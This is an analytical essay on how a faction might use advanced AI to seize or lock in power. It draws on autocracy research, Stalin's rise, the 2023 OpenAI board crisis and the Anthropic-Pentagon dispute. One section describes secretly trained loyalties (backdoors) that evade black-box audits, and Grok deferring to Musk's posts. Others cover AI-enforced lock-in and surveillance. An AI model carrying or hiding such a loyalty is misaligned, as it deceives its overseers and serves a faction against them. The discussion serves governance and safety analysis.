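The twelve directors of the fictional AI company agree that nobody should build a dangerous AI, but they may disagree about who should control their system once they are able to prevent that. One may want to give it to the United Nations, another may prefer their own government, and a third may think the company would do the job better than either. These differences matter little while competitors are close behind, because all twelve lose if the project fails and each needs the others' skills, money or votes.

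Once the project has succeeded, the directors no longer face a common threat, and their disagreement is about who will decide humanity's future. Someone who loses a dispute at an ordinary company can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, but a director who loses a dispute over decisive AI doesn't have that option. Even a director who doesn't want to rule therefore has to consider that a colleague might, and that it would be safer to act first. In 2017, OpenAI's founders shared a mission and were still years from building powerful AI, yet they fell out over the possibility that Musk would end up with absolute control.

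People who seize countries often don't settle beforehand who will hold power afterward. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz observe that many such groups seem to give little thought to what they will do after removing the old government. The officers who took over Sudan in 1958 had made few plans. Mauritania's plotters carried out their 2008 coup swiftly and efficiently, but had apparently not thought through who would sit on the new ruling council. Sometimes more than one plotter expects to be the leader.

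### Gains too small to revolt over

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), explains why such groups so often fail to share power. A dictator can rarely rule alone, and so governs with allies. No court can enforce their bargain, and any of them may turn to violence. Only the allies' threat to remove the dictator holds him to the bargain. Svolik modeled this threat formally in a 2009 paper. The threat is weaker than it looks, because the allies cannot see everything the dictator does and cannot be sure that a revolt would succeed.

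A much simpler version, with invented figures, shows the difficulty. Each of the company's twelve directors has a share of control worth 100 to them. The chair, who is one of the twelve, begins taking control from the others, who lose 5 each time. A successful revolt would restore the original shares, and a failed one would leave the rebels with nothing. Before the chair has taken anything, a revolt would succeed 95% of the time, and each gain by the chair lowers that chance by 5 percentage points.

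After the chair's first gain, a director who does nothing has 95. A revolt offers a 90% chance of getting back to 100, which is worth 90 on average, so doing nothing is better. After the second gain, doing nothing is worth 90 and a revolt is worth 85. After the tenth, the values are 50 and 45. A director who believes each time that the latest gain will be the last never has a reason to revolt, even by the time the chair has nearly everything.

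A director who could see where this was leading would revolt at once. Let *q* be the chance that a revolt succeeds, *h* what the director still holds, and *r* the probability that the chair will go on to take everything. Revolt is the better choice if

100·q > (1 − r)·h.

After the first gain, this holds once *r* passes about 5%. That would make the directors very alert, but the example overstates how alert they would be because it assumes that a successful revolt does no damage. If the fight destroyed a fifth of the project's value even when the rebels won, the directors would have to put the probability above 24% before a revolt was worth starting. They would also have to trust one another, since a director who speaks up alone may be the only one to leave.

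The outcome then depends on *r*, which depends on what the directors can see. A chair who wants to take over will look for ways to gain power that colleagues do not notice, or that look like good administration. The chair can also manage what colleagues know. Luo and Rozenas (2023), in *Ruling the Ruling Coalition*, model an autocrat who stays within a power-sharing agreement and consolidates power by shaping how information reaches the allies. For instance, a chair who briefs the directors one at a time can let each believe that all the others are content.

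Svolik calls a dictatorship a contested autocracy while the ruler's allies can threaten him, and an established autocracy once they can't. A ruler has to gain power several times in a row to get from the first to the second, so Svolik expects the change to be rare, but to keep happening in dictatorships of every kind.

### How dictators lose office

Svolik also counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than a natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or a vote by the ruling body. In the 303 cases where the cause is clear, insiders removed 205 leaders, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

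The count shows that the threat from allies is real, and that the most dangerous opponents of a ruling group's leader usually belong to the group. It doesn't measure how often allies restrain a ruler successfully, because it covers only leaders who were forced out. It leaves out, for example, a dictator who kept the bargain for fear of a coup and died of natural causes.

The public has often gained little when insiders seized power. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and ruled until an uprising in 2011. Hafez al-Asad's faction took over Syria's ruling party in 1970, and his family ruled the country for 54 years. Directors who remove an overbearing chair may likewise be taking the chair's place rather than protecting the group's promises, and they would give the same justification in either case.

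The allies of an established autocrat can no longer remove him, so his rule tends to end in other ways. An invading army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A faction with decisive AI could probably prevent both invasions and uprisings.

### Leaders who choose their overseers

The allies' threat also depends on how united they are. In a military government, officers who each command armed men can force the leader to consult them. But Geddes and colleagues point out that the leader gains from consulting them only if they can promise support in return. Officers in a new, divided or undisciplined army cannot make that promise, because their juniors may not obey them. Geddes and colleagues also note that insiders all want the regime to survive but compete with one another for power and resources, and a leader can use that competition against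 them.

Kenneth Kaunda, who led Zambia to independence in 1964, personally chose the members of his party's executive committee. In 1967 the party held its first internal elections, and the new committee split along ethnic and regional lines. Kaunda then took back control of the committee. He may well have sincerely wanted to reduce the conflict, but this left the committee with little ability to limit him. Geddes and colleagues conclude more generally that a leadership group cannot restrain a dictator who picks its members.

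Personalist regimes, in which one person holds power, made up 23% of autocracies in 1988, and their share has risen since, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist rule helps military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones, and that the death of a ruler who has concentrated great power is especially likely to cause a crisis. If a faction took control of an AI project, its leader's death might therefore set off a second, more dangerous struggle.

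### The General Secretary

When Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922, few people would have expected him to become the country's ruler. Lenin headed the government, Leon Trotsky ran the Red Army, and Grigory Zinoviev led the party in Petrograd and the Communist International. Stalin sat with them on the Politburo, the party's small ruling committee, but his new post was mostly paperwork. His office kept the personnel files and filled thousands of party jobs a year.

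Stalin's appointees included the local party secretaries, who had a large say in which delegates went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the General Secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power, because Stalin's appointees helped choose the people who kept him in office.

In December 1922, already very ill, Lenin dictated a note saying that Stalin had gathered enormous authority and might not use it carefully. He soon added that the party should give his job to somebody else. Senior party members heard the note in May 1924, after Lenin's death, when Stalin would have been fairly easy to remove. But Zinoviev and his ally Lev Kamenev were more afraid of Trotsky and his army, and they argued for keeping Stalin.

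Zinoviev and Kamenev changed their minds about Stalin within about a year. At the congress of December 1925 Kamenev openly opposed Stalin's leadership, and their side lost by 559 votes to 65. Nearly all of their support came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev's organisation had picked the delegates. Nikolai Bukharin helped Stalin to defeat Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. By the end of 1929 Stalin had exiled Trotsky and driven the other three from the Politburo, and he later had all four killed.

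Historians disagree about how much Stalin's control of appointments explains his rise. James Harris has argued that Stalin's office could barely keep up with the demand for staff, and that local secretaries supported Stalin mainly because he protected them from challengers in their own regions. On either account, he won through the loyalty of people his rivals thought unimportant. His opponents' mistakes also helped, and a less skilled politician in the same post might not have gained power.

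### Access, training and security

An AI project has administrative posts with the same potential. For example, someone has to decide who may use the most capable system, and for what. If that person can also withdraw permission, a rival may have to prepare for a decisive meeting with an older model than the faction uses. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues warn that senior people in a project or government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

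Whoever runs training decides what the system will do when two directors give it conflicting orders. A rule that the chief executive's order prevails will settle most later disputes in the chief executive's favour, though it looks like a sensible way to avoid confusion. Running training is also the job most like Stalin's as General Secretary, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A system loyal to one person can pass that loyalty on to the system that replaces it, much as the party secretaries Stalin appointed sent him friendly delegates.

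The head of security has a different advantage. This person investigates leaks and reads everyone's usage records, and may be the only director whose own records no colleague reads.

Suppose spies steal some of the invented company's files. The twelve directors let the security director suspend anyone's access for three days without a vote. After another theft they extend the limit to thirty days, and after a third they move the log of each person's orders to the AI into the security office. The directors adopt each measure in response to a real theft, and opposing any one of them would seem as pointless as revolting over a gain of 5.

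A year later, the security director and four others oppose the handover. The remaining seven are a majority, which is enough to decide the matter under the company's rules. But the security director suspends all seven on suspicion of leaking. The AI is designed to reject orders from people without valid credentials, so it now rejects the seven's orders and still obeys the other five.

### Five days at OpenAI

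In November 2023, OpenAI had a dispute between people with the formal right to decide and people with the means to get their way. The nonprofit's board had six members, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and explained very little else. Brockman resigned the same day.

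Nobody seriously disputed the directors' authority to dismiss Altman, but they controlled little besides that decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. It appointed a new interim chief executive instead. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and that their colleagues were welcome to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

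By the night of Tuesday 21 November, the company had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new members joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the board had acted within its authority but that his conduct had not required his removal.

It is hard to say which side was the faction when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman's supporters saw four board members trying to take over a company that others had built. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the dismissal resembles a late revolt by allies against a leader who had gradually moved beyond their control. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, testified in 2025 that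 he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to him. That happened after three members left earlier in 2023 and nobody replaced them.

The staff also had mixed motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them no reason to think he had done anything seriously wrong. They also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in danger. The letter probably worked somewhat like the radio broadcast in a coup, since each new signature made it riskier not to have signed.

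The employees' ability to leave restored Altman after the board, his formal overseer, had tried to remove him. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, a letter from the staff would have mattered less. The outcome might have depended on whose orders the systems accepted on the Friday afternoon. The board could have won if it had controlled the credentials, or Altman could have shut the board out before it finished its meeting.

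### Loyalties that colleagues cannot see

A faction could avoid an open struggle by giving the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favour one person or group. The rest of the directing group might then not know that it had lost control. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that somebody has created intentionally and not disclosed. An AI with the crudest kind would take one fixed action in one fixed situation, while an AI with the most flexible kind would judge for itself when and how to help.

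In the numerical example, a secret loyalty keeps *r* close to zero. The other directors still have their votes and their access, and the AI does what they ask on nearly every occasion, so they don't see the faction gaining power and don't resist. They may lose the ability to remove the faction's leader and not notice. The loyalty could also outlast a handover. If the directors gave the system to an international body as they had promised, the body would receive the offices, the computers and the legal authority, but the system could still favour somebody who had officially left.

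Davidson and colleagues think that officials or foreign adversaries might introduce secret loyalties into AI systems, but that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if AI has replaced their employees. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build in these loyalties without any other person knowing.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train demonstration versions of secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. It also reports that these loyalties go undetected in black-box audits, where testers can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. This does not show that a secret loyalty would go undetected by people who could also inspect the model's insides and its training records. It also does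 not show that a faction could make a loyalty last through years of retraining, or be confident that it would work when needed.

The paper also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. When users asked about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

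If that explanation is right, Grok did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody intended the behaviour. The behaviour was also easy to find, since the searches appeared on the screen. But the explanation would also mean that a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone ordering it to. A director who discovered a similar tendency in the company's system could truthfully say that nobody had put it there, and then decide not to remove it.

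Kwon and colleagues think people looking for a secret loyalty have one advantage over people looking for accidental misalignment, because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary. In a group of twelve directors, an auditor could give the system the same request in each director's name and compare the results. This would catch only a poorly hidden loyalty, and the auditor would have to be someone no faction had chosen.

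### Would a larger group be safer?

A faction needs seven votes to control a board of twelve and twenty-six to control a board of fifty, so a larger board is better protected if votes decide the matter. But a larger board is also more likely to include somebody dangerous. On the broad estimate for psychopathy, the chance that at least one independently chosen director has the condition is 42% on a board of twelve and 90% on a board of fifty.

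A larger group also has more potential objectors, but each may leave the objecting to someone else. Suppose any one director could stop a takeover by going public, but would suffer a personal loss half as large as their gain from seeing it stopped. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose also that the directors care only about their own gains and cannot consult one another. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each of two directors speaks out half the time, so both stay silent in 25% of cases. With twelve directors, each speaks out only about 6% of the time, and all of them stay silent in 47% of cases, rising to 49% with fifty directors.

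People with a conscience may not calculate like this. If each director had a 10% chance of speaking out whatever the others did, a group of twelve would all stay silent 28% of the time, and a group of fifty only about 0.5% of the time. Whether a larger group is safer therefore depends a good deal on whether its members would act from conviction or wait for a colleague to take the risk.

People who are willing to object still have to agree on a plan. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that insiders who are not cohesive enough to act together can lose their influence over a dictator, even where he shares power widely. OpenAI's board agreed to dismiss Sam Altman but did not stay united through the five days that followed.

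Formal procedures can make it harder for one faction to take control. Svolik argues that committees with fixed rules and regular meetings help allies see whether a ruler is keeping the bargain, citing China after the 1980s as an example. The World (2022) reports research by Leber and colleagues on China's leadership changes since Mao. Power-sharing lasted for more than three decades, and they attribute much of this to an old guard of experienced senior figures with their own loyal networks, who could restrain a leader if they trusted one another enough to coordinate. Xi Jinping nevertheless ended presidential term limits in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022, while the committees continued to meet.

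The nearest equivalent of an old guard in an AI project would be directors who each had their own copy of the records, their own engineering staff, and access that no single colleague could withdraw. Twelve such directors would probably be harder to overcome than fifty who got all their information from one security office. Rules that require several directors to authorise an important order also depend on this independence, because a faction that controls the credentials can supply the extra signatures itself.

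## How could outsiders force the directors to act?

Even honest and united directors can lose control of what their AI does. If the system obeys the twelve directors of the fictional company, anyone who can frighten them into giving an order can use it without breaking into it or understanding how it works.

Human subordinates offer some protection against coerced orders. Officers who see their president read out an order with a gunman at his side can guess that he doesn't mean it, and ignore it. An AI that checks only credentials would carry out the order, because the credentials would be genuine.

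### Six kinds of leverage

A government can compel directors by law, using fines, prison or seizure of the company. In 2013 an American court ordered Ladar Levison, who ran the encrypted email service Lavabit, to hand over keys that protected some 400,000 customers. Investigators wanted the messages of only one of them. The court fined Levison $5,000 a day until he complied and forbade him to discuss the order. He gave up the keys and closed the company. The directors of a powerful AI might not dare to close their company if the rest of the world depended on it.

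Outsiders can put commercial pressure on a company by withholding something it cannot do without. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, though no court had convicted it of a crime. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95% of its income. AI developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, helped to reverse Altman's dismissal within five days.

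Criminals and spies can threaten the directors or the people they love. In December 2004 armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, held their relatives hostage and told the officials to go to work as usual the next day. By that evening the gang had taken £26.5 million from the vault. A rule requiring two people's consent would not have stopped the robbery, because the gang held relatives of both officials.

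Outsiders could also blackmail a director by threatening to reveal a secret. In 1954 Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which Britain then punished with prison. They used the photographs to blackmail him, and he gave them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. His spying was a worse secret than the first, and they could threaten to reveal that too, so giving in once made it harder to stop. A director who issued one improper order under blackmail would likewise find it harder to refuse the next demand.

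A foreign intelligence service that infiltrates the project could misuse the system directly, without threatening anyone, or look for facts to use as leverage, such as a director's debts or parents living abroad. According to American prosecutors, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, and one of them looked up private data on more than 6,000 accounts.

A rival state can also threaten to attack. Early on 15 March 1939 Hermann Göring told Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, that German aircraft would bomb Prague unless he signed his country over, and Hácha signed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project, and if necessary attack its data centres, to stop it from becoming dominant. Such a threat would be most believable just before the project gained decisive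 capability, when the threatening state had most to lose by waiting.

Most of these methods are crimes or acts of war, and a careful project can guard against some of them as banks and embassies do. Legal and commercial pressure are harder to deal with because governments may use them openly, and sometimes should.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The best-documented attempt to compel an AI developer began as a contract negotiation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users use Claude for foreign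 intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses.

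Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Hegseth said it might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply what national defence requires, to take Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

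Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowed some of them six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, but contractors could not have known that from Hegseth's announcement in February.

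The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic hostile. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

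### One designation struck down and another upheld

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had reserved challenges under one of them for the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures before the end of the month. In Washington, the judges declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

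Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law used in the California case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. By the time of the ruling, the government had given up its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but could not impose sweeping penalties on one of them for criticising it.

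On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that it does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

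Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts by people with bad intentions, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that the law could now be used to coerce contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but some conservatives also disliked the designation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* had called it absurd to give Anthropic a label meant for foreign saboteurs.

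The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the appeals judges said they did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and that disagreement matters more in deciding whether this was coercion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). At that point the court had not announced a decision, and the designation was still in force.

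### An elected government and a private veto

Americans cannot vote Amodei out as they can a president. On that view, the government was refusing to let a private company decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. Cotra, who worries about a company outgrowing the state, also holds that private companies should not have the power of nations.

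The opposing argument is that, even if all of this is true, the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Ending Anthropic's contract would have removed the supposed veto. Forbidding the Treasury to use Claude, or telling a defence contractor to stop using it for unrelated work, did nothing more to protect military operations but made refusal very expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters.

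The evidence supports the government's right to make its demand, but it also supports Anthropic's objections to much of the punishment. A buyer may insist on its terms, and an elected government has especially good reason to do so in war. But the threats came before any finding that Anthropic was a security risk, and they went well beyond what the stated concern required. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) similarly argues that refusing contract terms may not count as speech, but the government can still break the law by punishing a company for what it has said.

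### When is outside pressure legitimate?

A tax inspector and an extortionist both threaten people with losses if they don't pay. The inspector's threat is a form of accountability because the inspector applies an existing rule that covers everybody, a taxpayer who disagrees can go to a judge, and the inspector is not allowed to double the bill to punish a taxpayer for complaining to a newspaper.

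The Pentagon's demand passes part of this test. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put the lawful-use clause into every AI contract, so other companies would have to accept it too. The dispute was also public, and independent judges heard it. But Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum and could contest the designation only after it had taken effect. The appeals court thought a later hearing was enough, but Lin did not.

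The test cannot depend on whether the directors feel coerced, because directors who had kept power long past the promised handover would call any attempt to remove them coercion, and might believe it. It is also not enough for the demand to be legal. Officials are the first to decide what the law permits, often in secret, and a legislature that never imagined cheap surveillance of everyone has not really approved it. A demand from the executive alone is also weaker evidence of public consent than one that the legislature has debated and the courts can review. This matters especially because most of the estimated risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government.

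The dispute with Anthropic was a mild case because either side could stop doing business with the other. If one company had decisive capability, the government could not turn to another supplier, so it would have to accept the company's terms or force it to comply. A president who believed that the company might soon be too powerful for him to control would have little reason to wait for a court. Henderson pointed to the more immediate danger that whoever replaced Anthropic would know that refusing a demand might bring the same label. A penalty imposed on one developer can therefore influence all the others.

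### The advantage of being unable to comply

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that being free to give in can be a weakness in bargaining. Threatening someone gains you little if you know they cannot do what you want. American bankers had already applied this idea in the 1870s, when robbers were seizing cashiers at night and forcing them to open vaults. The banks fitted time locks that nobody could open before morning, so kidnapping a cashier no longer got robbers into the vault at night. The Belfast gang got around such protection by sending its victims to work at the usual hour.

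The twelve directors could limit themselves in a similar way. They could have the AI wait three days before acting on a major order, require seven signatures, or build it to reject certain orders, including unlawful ones, no matter who gives them. Suppose each threatened director has a one-in-five chance of secretly alerting the police, independently of the others. If any director can give the order alone, a coercer needs to threaten only one, and there is an 80% chance that the police aren't alerted. If the order needs seven signatures, the coercer has to threaten at least seven directors, and that chance falls to 21% or less. The three-day wait would then give the police time to act.

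But the inability has to be real. From 2014 Apple designed iPhones so that it could not read the data on a locked one. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software to disable some of those protections on a dead gunman's phone. Apple estimated that six to ten people could do it in two to four weeks. It fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after somebody else opened the phone. Apple could have complied, though not immediately. The appeals judges made much the same point about Anthropic, which could not alter a deployed model but could train the next one differently. If directors can retrain their AI, outsiders can force them to remove its limits.

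An outsider may also want the project destroyed and not care whether the directors can obey. A time lock will not deter a rival state that believes it can stop an AI project only by attacking it. If the directors have given up the power to halt the project quickly, they have also lost their best way to prevent the attack.

The same limits cost time in a genuine emergency. If the program that halts large training runs began to shut down hospital computers by mistake, three days would be much too long. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a coercer would succeed without the lock and *D* the damage that would follow. Let *e* be the yearly chance of an emergency that cannot wait and *H* the harm done by waiting. The lock is worth having if

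p·D > e·H.

With *p* at 1%, *D* at 100 and *e* at 10%, the lock does more good than harm if the harm from waiting is below 10, and more harm than good if it is above 10. Nobody knows the real figures. The United States has chosen speed for its nuclear weapons. The president alone can order their use, because an enemy's missiles could arrive in about half an hour. The country accepts the risk that the president might be frightened, deceived or unwell.

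Directors might try to avoid the choice by allowing an emergency override, but then someone coercing them would only have to cause an emergency or force them to declare one. They could instead make it quick to stop the AI and slow to give it new powers. That would help the hospitals, but a government that wanted to train its own dangerous AI would then have a reason to threaten the directors until they stopped the program that prevented it.

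If the directors made the criteria for exemptions unchangeable so that nobody could extort a change, a court that found those criteria unjust could not have them corrected either.

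## Could a small group make its own values permanent?

Exemption criteria that nobody can change are a small example of lock-in. The people who control a powerful AI might try to make a whole society's values just as permanent. Past rulers have tried this, and their failures show what a successful attempt would have to overcome.

In 221 BC King Zheng of Qin conquered the last of the rival Chinese states and took the title First Emperor. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the emperor wanted his heirs to call themselves Second Emperor, Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations. He ordered officials to burn most privately owned works of history and philosophy so that scholars could not use the past to criticise him, and he sent expeditions to find a drug that would make him immortal. When he died on a journey in 210 BC, his chief minister and a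 palace eunuch hid the death, forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. Revolts began the next year, and the last Qin ruler surrendered in 206 BC.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) examines why governments have been unstable and argues that AI could remove nearly all the causes.

| What ended or changed the regime | Example | What AI might change |
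|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death | An AI that holds the ruler's values does not age |
| Heirs disputed the succession | The forged order of 210 BC | No vacancy arises |
| Later leaders changed their minds | Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets after Mao | A copy of the original AI checks later decisions |
| Subjects or soldiers revolted | The risings against Qin | Loyal machines do the work and the fighting |
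| Outside rivals were stronger, or visibly better off | Germany's defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | One group dominates the world, so it has no rivals |
| New technology changed people's beliefs | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Discoveries run out, or the rulers stop them |

### Storing values and enforcing them

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, an institution supported by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that people could build such an institution, but don't predict that anyone will.

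The founders' values have to be preserved in enough detail to settle cases the founders never imagined. Written texts do this badly. Christians, for example, cannot ask the Bible's writers about embryo research. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, and consult it whenever a hard question arose.

Digital copies can also avoid the small errors that build up when people pass on a tradition. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage in a given period, and the institution keeps whatever most copies agree on. With three copies, the chance of losing the original is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

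The AI may stop acting on those values even if they are stored perfectly, because it has to learn about a changing world and learning may alter its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a state that the institution has tested. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order and see whether they agree. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' conclusions, the institution could prevent them from encountering it, or even halt philosophy altogether.

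These precautions work against good changes as well as bad ones, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. A system that slaveholders had built to preserve their values would treat a convincing argument against slavery as a fault.

The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so giving each of 8 billion people a full-time AI observer would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the bill after ten years would be somewhere between about 2% of the world's 2022 output and more than all of it. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a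 competing power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

### A constitution that lasted by changing

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar scheme in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power writes a constitution, builds an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and makes every military and police machine obey that AI. The power periodically reloads the original AI to check that later systems have not strayed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

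The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, far longer than the First Emperor's arrangements lasted, partly because Americans could amend it, which they have done 27 times. The framers did bar any amendment before 1808 that would have restricted the import of slaves. Slavery ended nationwide only in 1865, through an amendment ratified after a civil war.

Judges have also changed what the words mean in practice. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that racially segregated trains did not violate this guarantee, but in 1954 it ruled that segregated public schools did. The Congress that proposed the amendment in 1866 also funded segregated schools in Washington. If the judges of 1954 had been able to consult perfect copies of that Congress's members, many of the copies might have advised them to allow school segregation.

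MacAskill thinks the American founders may still influence the very distant future if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds its liberal ideals into AI that enforces the law. But those ideals would include two centuries of corrections that some of the founders would have rejected. If a small group had AI that faithfully enforced its values from the start, those values would not be corrected in this way unless the group had provided for it.

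### What would have to be true

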